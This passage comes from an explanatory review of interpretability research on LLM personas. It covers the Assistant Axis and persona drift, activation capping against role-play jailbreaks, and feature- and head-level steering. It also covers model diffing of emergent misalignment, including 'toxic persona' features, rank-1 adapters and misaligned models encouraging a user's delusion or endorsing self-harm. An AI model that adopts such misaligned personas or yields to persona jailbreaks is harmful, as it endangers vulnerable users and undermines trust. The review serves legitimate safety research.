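They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these role vectors vary most. The leading component was nearly the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it had correlations above 0.92 between models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were towards the other. Ordinary replies lay very near the consultants' end of this component, but around the middle of the other components.

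Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as another difference of means, the average for the default character minus the average for all fully adopted roles. The axis points in a similar direction to the leading component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 would mean the same direction).

The axis seems to come partly from pretraining, before a model is trained to be an assistant. The components in Gemma's base model were almost identical to those in the fine-tuned one. Steering two base models towards the Assistant end of the axis made them complete "My job is to" with supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and with religious callings less often.

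Steering the fine-tuned models away from the Assistant end made them take on other identities more readily. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen normally named its developer, Alibaba, but the steered model gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger steering shifted Llama and Gemma into mystical, poetic prose.

The axis also tracks persona drift, in which a model gradually stops behaving like its usual character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing. They moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

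Moving away from the Assistant isn't always harmful. A model's position on the axis after one turn correlated moderately (0.39–0.52) with how often it complied with a harmful request in the next. But "angel" and "demon" are similarly far from the Assistant, and the demon complied more often. The axis measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, but not which character it has moved towards.

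### Capping the axis

Constantly pushing a model towards the Assistant could harm its abilities, so Lu and colleagues designed a correction that applies only when the reading falls too low. If $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is the lowest reading allowed, activation capping changes the stream to

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Despite its name, the cap here keeps the reading from falling below $\tau$. When $\tau$ is 5, a reading of 7 gives a minimum of zero, so nothing changes. A reading of 2 gives a minimum of −3, so the formula adds $3v$ and raises the reading to 5.

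The researchers applied capping to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the threshold $\tau$ near the typical reading for the default Assistant. They tested it on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests, which had worked 65–89% of the time on the unmodified models. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, or "roughly 50%" in Anthropic's own summary. Overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. However, Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold based on results from these same tests, so the trade-off might be somewhat worse on new ones.

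The evidence that capping prevents harm from drift comes from replaying individual conversations. In one, Qwen encouraged a user who believed they were awakening a conscious AI, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. With capping, Qwen hedged and did not reinforce the belief. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. The user's messages stayed the same in each replay, so these cases don't show how a real conversation would have continued.

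Other studies suggest limits to what the Assistant Axis captures. *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some of 23 frontier models during long coding sessions, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some drifted almost immediately. Coding therefore doesn't reliably keep a model in character, although the short conversations used to study the axis had suggested it does.

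*Social Priors* (2026) used Lu and colleagues' published directions to steer how much money Qwen 3 32B sent in a test of trust. Across all the directions and layers tried, the largest change was $0.42. A direction that changes how a model presents itself may have little effect on its decisions.

A direction's effect can also depend on the character the model is already playing. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) took a direction for the Assistant's preferences between tasks and pushed six personas along it. The direction worked for all of them, and reversing the push changed the chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to 95% on average. But on open-ended questions, it seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian.

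### Can one vector replace a role prompt?

If a persona is a direction, it should be possible to save the vector, delete the role description from the prompt, and add the vector instead. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested a version of this with prompts such as "As a doctor, review this launch plan". He measured the effect of the persona by comparing the residual stream with and without it, and did the same for the task:

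$$\Delta_X = h_{\text{persona}} - h_{\text{baseline}}, \qquad \Delta_Y = h_{\text{task}} - h_{\text{baseline}}$$

The baseline prompt has a neutral persona ("a thoughtful person") and a neutral task. The test replaces the residual stream at the last token of the full prompt with the baseline plus the separate persona and task shifts, $h_{\text{baseline}} + \Delta_X + \Delta_Y$. The resulting change in the model's probabilities for the next ten tokens is measured by KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. In Gemma-2-2B, the median over 48 combinations of persona and task was only 0.07 at layer 10 and 0.23 at layer 14, so persona and task combine almost by addition at that position.

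The persona description was still in the prompt during this test. When Xu removed it, the output diverged from the original by 3.05, and inserting the stored vector reduced the divergence only to 2.84. Even inserting the exact state from the full prompt reduced it only to 2.64, so the failure wasn't due to the approximation. Inserting the vector at up to nine layers didn't help much either.

Xu's explanation is that the model keeps using the persona description as it writes. Attention heads can copy information from the description at every new token, and a vector placed at one position can't replace that. In another test, he looked for words typical of each persona, such as "redundancy" for an engineer. They appeared in 16 of 24 replies with the full prompt, in 15 when he subtracted the persona's effect at the last prompt token, and in only one when he deleted the description.

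Xu inserted the vector at a single position, while persona steering normally adds one at every token of the reply. He also used only small models and judged the replacement by ten tokens. The finding rules out storing a role prompt in one vector at the end of the prompt, but it does not show whether repeated steering can produce a similar character.

*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) suggests that steering comes closer to replacing the prompt but doesn't fully do so. Adding a vector for an occupation produced that role strongly in Qwen and weakly in Llama. In single answers, the vector made the role no clearer than a role prompt did, and in Llama it did 19–20 percentage points worse. Combining the prompt with a weak push along the vector raised the success rate by 5.0–7.8 points over the prompt alone. The gain came from questions outside the role's field, where the prompt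 might have had less influence.

Xu's account of prompted personas can't fully explain trained ones. A model fine-tuned for a trait has no role description in its prompt, so its weights must produce the same character in another way.

### Breaking a direction into learned features

A direction gives one number for a trait that may have many parts. Sparse autoencoders can separate some of them. In its simplest form, an autoencoder turns the stream $h$ into a long list of feature values $z$, rebuilds the stream from that list, and learns by minimising a loss $L$:

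$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d, \qquad L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The autoencoder learns the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$, while ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two parts of the loss. The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt stream $\hat{h}$, and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few at a time.

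Suppose the stream contains one property with strength 1, its feature direction has length 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The loss is lowest when the feature's value is 0.9, which gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19. Leaving the feature out would give a loss of 1. If the property's strength is only 0.05, the loss is lowest when the feature is left out. A trait made up of many very weak signals might therefore be partly missing from the features. More recent autoencoders use other penalties and reduce some of these distortions.

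Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, searched for Big Five features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. They had the model write 12,000 social media posts with different levels of each trait, then averaged the layer 19 activations separately for high-trait and low-trait posts. They used a public autoencoder with 32,768 features to convert the two averages into feature values, and ranked the features by the difference between those values.

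To steer a trait, the researchers added the directions of features that were more active in the high-trait set and subtracted those of features that were more active in the low-trait set. A search then chose how many features of each kind to use and how strongly to apply them. The search rewarded text that resembled examples of the trait and penalised lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

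The best setting for extraversion used only 9 features that raise the trait and 4 that lower it. Openness used 25 that raise it, and conscientiousness used 18 that raise it and 21 that lower it. Courtis and Hu suggest that the model represents extraversion with fewer features than openness because extraversion has clearer linguistic markers.

The evidence for this is weak. The initial search allowed at most 25 features of each kind, and openness reached that limit, so a larger number might have worked better. Openness was also the trait that the method controlled least well. Judge models correctly identified the text with raised openness in 50% of cases, and people did so in 30%. The figures were 74% and 65% for extraversion, and over 90% for conscientiousness and neuroticism. On the automatic measure of resemblance, steering against openness scored higher than steering towards it. The search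 may therefore have reached 25 features because it hadn't found the right ones. Comparisons between traits would be more convincing if several autoencoders and models gave similar counts.

Coherence also dropped sharply when Courtis and Hu raised neuroticism with a steering strength above about 20. By contrast, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) reports almost no loss of performance from steering personality with autoencoder features. Some of its features were active on words related to the trait, and others at commas, full stops and conjunctions. Features active at punctuation could summarise a whole phrase, which would suit a trait better than responding to one word.

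Features are more informative when researchers examine what each one does. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of text from Gemma-3-4B: ordinary assistant replies, role-play as a janitor, a teacher, a robot or a dog, and stories about characters. They removed features that were rare, equally common in all three kinds of text, or tied to the wording of the prompt. This left 108 to 225 features in each of three layers. They then steered each feature in both directions and had a judge model describe the effect.

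The role-play characters were built on top of the Assistant. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from all four characters, including a dog. Most features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost absent from stories. The characters differed more in deeper layers, where features for particular tones and subjects appeared.

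Danilov and colleagues also found features that distinguish speaking as a character from describing one. One was active in 8% of ordinary replies but in over 90% of role-play. Another appeared in 4% of ordinary replies, but in 23% of those to users who expressed stress. The Assistant could then become theatrical and add stage directions, and turning the feature down restored its usual manner. The Assistant Axis may partly measure this feature when a conversation becomes emotional, though the researchers call the feature only a correlate of the drift in such conversations.

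To label the features, the researchers raised each one to twice its peak activation, well outside its normal range. A feature's effect at that strength may differ from its usual role, and the same is true of the neurons that made a model claim a new identity. The evidence on when the features are active doesn't have this problem.

### Attention heads and the loss of coherence

Personality Activation Search (PAS), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, looks for a trait in individual attention heads. Zhu, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models*, designed it to make a model answer like a particular person. They take that person's answers to a 120-item questionnaire and train a probe on each head's output $x$:

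$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot x}}$$

The vector $\theta$ contains the probe's learned weights, and $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that $x$ comes from a positive example. Zhu and colleagues keep the heads whose probes predict best on answers held back from training. They then add a multiple of each probe's direction to its head's output and search for the strength that best reproduces the person's answers.

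A test with a longer, 300-item questionnaire covered 300 people. The score is the average distance between the model's answers and the person's, added up over the five traits, so lower is better. With Llama-3-8B, PAS scored 4.41, compared with 5.96 for examples in the prompt and 7.45 for direct preference optimisation. PAS's answers were still off by an average of almost 0.9 points on a five-point scale. The 300 items include the 120 used to fit the method, so not all the questions were new.

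PAS was also the head-shifting method that came last in Deng and colleagues' comparison, which asked for extreme traits in open-ended replies. One possible reason is that the probes PAS uses to find its directions may partly learn to recognise agreement, because their positive examples end in "Yes" and their negative ones in "No". Recognising agreement would help more with a questionnaire than with a conversation. Zhu and colleagues did find that PAS beat the other methods they tested in open-ended writing, but they were imitating five individuals, and a GPT-4o judge compared the replies.

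Izawa and colleagues chose heads differently and got stronger effects. They calculated a persona vector for the whole attention layer and scored each head by how much of that vector it supplies:

$$\text{score}_i = (\Delta o_i\, W_i) \cdot v_{\text{attn}}$$

Here $\Delta o_i$ is the difference in head $i$'s average output between target and neutral replies, $W_i$ converts that difference into a vector in the residual stream, and $v_{\text{attn}}$ is the attention layer's persona vector. The formula applies the neuron breakdown to attention heads.

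In each of two models, Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads in a single layer that had the highest scores for all six traits tested, which ranged from humorous and passionate to evil and sycophantic. These "style modulation heads" were heads 3, 5 and 28 of layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, and heads 24, 30 and 32 of layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Setting the high-scoring heads in layer 20 and two other Qwen layers to zero made prompted traits drop sharply, while removing random heads did not. General knowledge and coherence stayed stable.

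The same heads serve every trait, so finding them doesn't separate humour from sycophancy. The difference must lie in what the heads write, so a researcher still needs a direction for each trait. The heads may be less concentrated in other models, since Gemma 3 12B and a larger Qwen model had such heads in several layers.

The main advantage of steering through them is more coherent text. Pushing harder along an ordinary persona vector strengthens the trait until the replies stop making sense. Standard tests can miss this. In Izawa and colleagues' experiments, MMLU scores changed by at most half a per cent for every trait but hallucination, even when the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent. They therefore had a judge model score both trait and coherence from 0 to 100, and calculated the average trait score achievable while keeping coherence at 80 or higher.

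| Place steered | Humour added to Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination added to Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward layer | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Three selected heads | 60.7 | 38.5 |

Steering the selected heads gave the best trade-off in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. All three exceptions on Llama involved strengthening a harmful trait, where steering the residual stream after attention worked better. Izawa and colleagues think the residual stream carries unrelated information that steering amplifies, and that the heads carry less of it. Harmful behaviour may depend on more than style and so require changes outside the selected heads too.

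### Comparing the four units

These studies used different models, traits and scores, so their results can't give a single ranking. Each unit also answers a somewhat different question.

| Unit | Precision | Cost of finding it | Side effects | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Allow very small edits, but may have other jobs | 1,000 to 36,000 questions per trait | Losses in arithmetic, of disputed size | Which terms of the calculation change |
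| Direction | One vector per trait, which can also move related traits | About 200 replies per trait | Incoherent text when pushed hard | How far the model's state has moved towards the trait |
| Learned features | Often have a meaning people can name | A trained autoencoder, then a search for features | Incoherent text when pushed hard in one study, almost no loss in another | What the trait may consist of |
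| Attention heads | A few heads can serve many traits | About 200 replies, then a score for each head | Usually less loss of coherence than steering the stream | Where information about the persona enters the stream |

A direction is a better starting point than a list of neurons for measuring a trait. It takes little compute and includes even small contributions from both attention heads and neurons. It is also easy to compare over time, as in the drift experiments. But *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) notes that steering vectors can work unevenly across prompts and steer too strongly, so a direction that measures a trait well may not control it well.

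Learned features are better than neurons for explanation when their labels are accurate. But Izawa and colleagues cite evidence that an autoencoder can learn different features if it starts from different random weights. Neurons don't have this problem because they are part of the original model, though their meanings are harder to state.

NPTI changes traits strongly through neurons, yet Izawa and colleagues found that steering the output of any one feed-forward layer had little effect. The difference may come from the number of layers changed. NPTI changes neurons throughout the network, and it also worked less well when limited to a few layers. An attention layer could introduce the persona, which neurons in many later layers then turn into particular words. If so, strong control through either attention or neurons would not show that the trait is stored only there.

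## What changes inside a model when fine-tuning changes its personality?

Most of the searches described so far compare a single model's internals as it plays two different characters. After fine-tuning, a developer has two models, the original and the trained one, and comparing their internals can show what the training changed. Researchers call this model diffing and have used it mainly to study emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on bad examples from a narrow domain.

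### How model diffing works

A researcher can compare two models' weights, activations or learned features. Weights are the simplest to compare, because the researcher can subtract one set from the other without running either model on text. The difference is hard to interpret, because each weight's effect depends on the others, and a large change can matter less than a small one.

To compare activations, the researcher runs both models on the same text. If $h_0(x)$ is the original model's residual stream at some layer for prompt $x$, and $h_1(x)$ is the fine-tuned model's, the average difference over $N$ prompts is

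$$\delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h_1(x_n) - h_0(x_n)\big)$$

The prompts are identical, so the difference must come from the training. To compare features, the researcher passes both models' activations through the same sparse autoencoder and subtracts each feature's average value in the original model from its average in the fine-tuned model.

Many of these differences are unrelated to the new behaviour. Suppose training on bad medical advice raises a feature for medical vocabulary from 0.1 to 0.6 and a feature for sarcasm from 0.1 to 0.3. The vocabulary feature rose more, but only because the training data was medical. In a second model trained on good medical advice, the vocabulary feature also reaches 0.6, while sarcasm stays at 0.1. Comparing the two trained models therefore removes the vocabulary difference and leaves a difference of 0.2 for sarcasm.

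The last step is to test whether a difference causes the behaviour by intervening on it. If it does, adding the difference to the original model should produce the behaviour, and removing it from the fine-tuned model should reduce it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tests the addition. It averages the difference in activations between a base model and a narrowly fine-tuned one over identical prompts, then adds the result to a model's layers while it answers questions on other subjects.

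### Persona features in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the features behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code and, separately, on wrong answers in eight other fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. Their autoencoder had learned 2.1 million features from activations on ordinary pretraining text.

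The researchers ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 and selected the ten features that produced the most misalignment while keeping incoherent replies to 10% or less. The feature with the strongest effect ranked #10 by increase in activation, and another of the selected ten ranked #573, so the size of the increase helped narrow the candidates but was a poor predictor of their effects.

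Wang and colleagues call #10 the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting the direction from the misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including one that is most active on long passages of satirical bad advice.

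Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature made it recommend more illegal acts but did not reduce its accuracy, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did. Models trained on obviously wrong advice had higher values for a "sarcasm in fiction" feature than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and gave more absurd answers. No trained model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the pattern produced by any single feature.

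Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious or sarcastic. When the model is fine-tuned on bad advice, strengthening such a character lowers the loss because it makes that advice more probable. The model also picks up the character's other habits, so it starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects.

A little further training reversed most of the change. The researchers took a model misaligned by insecure code and trained it on correct code for 35 steps, or 120 examples by their count. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one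 retrained on code, which suggests the health advice suppressed the broad misbehaviour without undoing the original training. The speed of recovery may also be overstated, since Rao and colleagues found that most of the recovery they studied disappeared once they controlled for reply length.

### The same search in four open models

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. It compared each model trained on bad medical, legal or security advice with one trained on good advice in the same field.

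Most of the 200 features that rose most in each comparison had no obvious connection to misalignment. Many responded to particular tokens or to the structure of a prompt. But in all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose, and features for refusal, empathy, crisis response and the assistant's identity fell.

The researchers used the features' descriptions to choose 126 candidates, and 25 of these caused misalignment when used to steer a well-behaved model. The strongest was a Gemma 3 27B feature that is active on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" mode. It made 62% of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Steering can evidently push a feature harder than training does, so these rates don't measure how much each feature contributes to a fine-tuned model's behaviour. The strongest feature in Qwen2.5-7B made only 16%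 of replies misaligned, less than fine-tuning did.

Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with features chosen at random from the same top 200. These features almost never caused misalignment, so the descriptions had helped to identify the ones that do. As in GPT-4o, how much a feature increased did not predict its effect.

In Qwen and Gemma 2, weakening the feature that caused the most misalignment did not consistently repair the fine-tuned models. A feature that can cause bad behaviour is therefore not necessarily the main cause of it in a particular model. Restoring a feature that training had weakened often worked well. In the Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening one such feature, which represents the assistant describing its own role, reduced misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to weaken the model's usual character as well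 as strengthen a worse one.

### Rank-1 adapters

Emergent misalignment requires only a tiny change to the weights. Wang and colleagues summarise experiments by Turner and colleagues (2025), who tried a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, on a single weight matrix.

A natural choice for this matrix is $W_2$, which turns a feed-forward layer's neuron values into an addition to the residual stream. At rank 1, LoRA's addition $BA$ consists of a single column $B$ and a single row $A$. If $c$ is the list of the layer's neuron values, its new output is

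$$\text{FFN}'(x) = c\,(W_2 + BA) = \text{FFN}(x) + (c \cdot B)\,A$$

At each token, the adapter adds a multiple of the same vector, $A$, and the number $c \cdot B$ sets the multiple. If this number is 3 at one token and −0.5 at the next, the adapter adds $3A$ and then $-0.5A$. It works like one extra neuron that takes the other neurons in its layer as input. In LLaMA-3-8B, it would have 18,432 trained numbers, while $W_2$ has nearly 59 million.

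Adapters of this size were enough to produce emergent misalignment. Across their experiments, Turner and colleagues also found it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while staying 99% coherent.

Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed the difference between a similar model's average activations on misaligned and aligned replies. Steering the original model along this direction made it misaligned, and removing the direction from many different misaligned models made them better behaved. They also found separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment. In a model with several rank-1 adapters, different adapters seemed to specialise in different kinds.

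The claim that misaligned models share a direction depends partly on how researchers measure similarity. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) extracted directions from Qwen2.5 models trained on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The financial and sports directions looked similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.57. But activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. After the researchers corrected for this, the similarity fell to 0.04. The highest similarity between directions from different datasets was 0.27, for code and medicine, compared with 0.75–0.84 for separate training runs on the same insecure code.

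The interventions also showed limited overlap between models. Removing a medical model's own direction from the most effective group of layers reduced its misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%. Removing it from every layer reduced them to 3%, but made the text less coherent. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model did not reduce them.

### Repairing a model with 17 attention heads

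In an exploratory 2026 experiment, a researcher searched a misaligned model for the parts that could repair it. The model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. The researcher divided it into 1,008 units, consisting of 784 attention heads and 224 slices of 2,368 feed-forward neurons each.

To test a unit, the researcher ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same question and copied the unit's values from the original into the fine-tuned one. The researcher first tested the 200 units that the adapter had changed most, then combined the most helpful ones, adding each only if it moved the model towards safe answers without changing its results on school science questions too much. The final set contained 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no neurons.

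A language model then judged answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which method had produced them.

| Version of the model | Safe answers out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Original | 30 |
| Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Fine-tuned, with 17 heads copied from the original | 27 |
| Fine-tuned, with three good examples in the prompt | 23 |
| Fine-tuned, with one direction removed | 10 |

The units the adapter changed most were not the ones with the largest effects (rank correlation −0.17). In models of this kind, the adapter acts on the feed-forward layers, but the repair used only attention heads. One possible explanation is that the heads pass on something that an altered feed-forward layer wrote earlier. Copying clean values into the heads would interrupt this, even if training had never changed them. If so, comparing weights would show where the change begins, while the repair would show a later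 point where it can be stopped.

Copying heads from the original model restores its values for each question and token, while removing a single direction makes the same kind of change everywhere. The comparison is therefore not quite fair, and the better result from copying heads doesn't show that the heads store the bad advice.

The direction was also poor at creating the behaviour. Adding it to the original model reduced safe answers from 14 to 9 out of 15, but adding a random direction of the same size also reduced them, to 12. This conflicts with the stronger steering results above, although 15 questions are too few to be sure. The researcher trained each model only once. A similar repair in Llama-3.1-8B raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, after the researcher adjusted one setting of the search.

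### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also changes a model's activations on text unrelated to the training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some had become misaligned through training on bad advice, and others played a guessing game with a secret word. One had learned a preference for cats from number sequences.

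The researchers took 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between each model and its original at each of the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words with a method called Patchscope. It inserts each average into a prompt that makes the model repeat a token, and records which tokens the model predicts. For the cat model, the top predictions included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Depending on the model, 20–80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training.

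Steering with the differences revealed even more. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered financial model wrote about high-growth stocks.

To check that they weren't reading too much into these words, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. The agent could also send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models. An agent without the activation differences did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

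The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by always making baking words more likely, whatever the text. To test this, they restored the original model's value along the difference and left everything else in the fine-tuned model alone:

$$h' = h_1 - \hat{\delta}\,\big(\hat{\delta} \cdot (h_1 - h_0)\big)$$

Here $\hat{\delta}$ is the average difference scaled to length 1. If the fine-tuned model has a value of 3 along $\hat{\delta}$ and the original has a value of 1, the 3 is replaced with 1. This replacement made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, which is expected if the trace is a form of overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but its activations had changed so much that almost any replacement disrupted the model.

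Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts the agent usually failed. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may therefore be poor stand-ins for commercial ones. With their method, they found little or no trace of broad chat training. This warning applies to most of the evidence above, because the misaligned models were trained briefly on a single kind of data. Wang and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own search, because they already knew what bad behaviour to look for and could easily produce it.

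### New machinery or existing machinery?

Fine-tuning could change a model's personality by creating new internal features or by changing how the model uses existing ones. Most of the evidence from emergent misalignment suggests that the model uses existing features differently, but the methods are also better at finding those. An autoencoder trained before fine-tuning can only describe a change in terms of features it has already learned, so it would miss a new feature or represent it as a mixture of old ones.

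Reinforcement learning provides better evidence. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, it also became broadly misaligned, and references to a "bad boy" persona or to DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak, sometimes appeared in its written reasoning. The model must have learned of these characters earlier, because a reward is a single number and contains no example of how an evil character talks.

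Trait directions also appear during pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* took directions from base-model checkpoints of Olmo-3 and used them to steer a later chat version. A sycophancy direction taken after 210 billion tokens of pretraining raised the chat model's sycophancy score by 16 points. The effects of early evil directions were mostly within the noise, but every evil direction taken after 2.9 trillion tokens or more raised the evil score, by 7 to 20 points.

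Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated features that cause misalignment, and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents, even when they were reformatted as replies, did not reliably cause misalignment without also making the model incoherent. They also had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the documents. Training Gemma 3 on these produced misalignment rates of up to 10.4%, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were inspired by random documents. They suggest that the model may already represent a villainous character, and that training only attaches it to the assistant's role. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the effects of the question-and-answer format or of machine-written prose.

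Drake and Eberstadt found a case where fine-tuning may build something new. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, using LoRA adapters of different ranks and full fine-tuning, which changes every weight. They measured whether training had moved the model's activations towards the misaligned persona (a positive cosine) or away from it.

| Training method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the persona direction |
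|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The proposed explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so strengthening an existing character that would write such code is an easier way to lower the loss. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill without strengthening the character. The evidence for a separate skill is indirect, mainly that full fine-tuning never moved the model towards the character, even temporarily.

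This pattern does not always hold. Full fine-tuning of the same model on bad medical advice made about 22% of its answers misaligned. Smaller Qwen models trained on insecure code showed no peak at low ranks, and full fine-tuning on insecure code does misalign GPT-4o. Whether training reuses an existing character therefore seems to depend on the model, the data, and how many weights can change.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether fine-tuning simply wears away the assistant's earlier training. All their fine-tuned chat models had moved back towards the base model, by about the same fraction of their total change. These included the models fine-tuned on secure code, which behaved well, so losing some of the assistant's training was not enough to make a model misaligned.

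A third possibility is that fine-tuning damages the mechanism a model uses to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer questionnaires while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o's characters became cruder after training on insecure code. On the Big Five Inventory, it chose one of the two extreme ratings 60% of the time, compared with 30% before fine-tuning and 27% after training on secure code.

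To look for an internal counterpart, they recorded the residual stream of Qwen3-235B under 1,000 persona descriptions and calculated how many directions the differences between personas effectively used:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. Four directions with equal variation give a value of 4, while variations of 13, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. The value was lower in the insecure-code model than in the original or the secure-code model, most clearly in the final layers. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so the difference could partly reflect a particular training run. But the lower value is compatible with the model reusing an existing character, since a model could strengthen one character while becoming worse at telling the others apart.

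### Models given a benign character

Very few researchers have looked inside models fine-tuned for a harmless personality. Even studies of character in general tend to use bad traits. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, trains models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up.

Sun and colleagues' weight differences for the Big Five traits partly answer this question. Adding them to a model changes its personality, so they contain the traits, but this doesn't show which neurons or heads use them. The cat-loving model is also relevant because it has a harmless preference with a readable trace, although loving cats is much narrower than being warm or extraverted.

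Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared how true a model internally represents statements to be when it plays different kinds of character. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures, then tested it on false statements that each figure would have believed. For Darwin, one such statement was that a luminiferous aether exists. A probe used the model's activations to estimate how true the model represented each statement to be, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

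Fine-tuning on 300 questions and answers in character raised the false statements by only 0.05. The recipe of Maiya and colleagues, which also has the model write about itself in character, raised them by 0.12. In an emergently misaligned model the rise was 0.28, but it was measured on different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it is not strictly comparable with the other two.

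The models ranked in a somewhat different order on behaviour. When challenged about a false statement, the models trained on questions and answers defended it 14% of the time, those trained with the longer recipe 62%, and the misaligned model 56%. Two ways of training a model to play the same historical figure can thus produce quite different degrees of commitment, and the probe detects part of that difference. The probe doesn't show where the figure's manner of speaking or other traits are stored.

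Maiya and colleagues' 11 personas would suit a fuller comparison because the trained models are public and most of the characters are harmless. The traces left by this training might be harder to read than those left by narrow training, since it covers many subjects. But every example for a given persona shares the same character, and this kind of regularity left clear traces in Minder and colleagues' models.

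## How can control of a trait be told apart from correlation?

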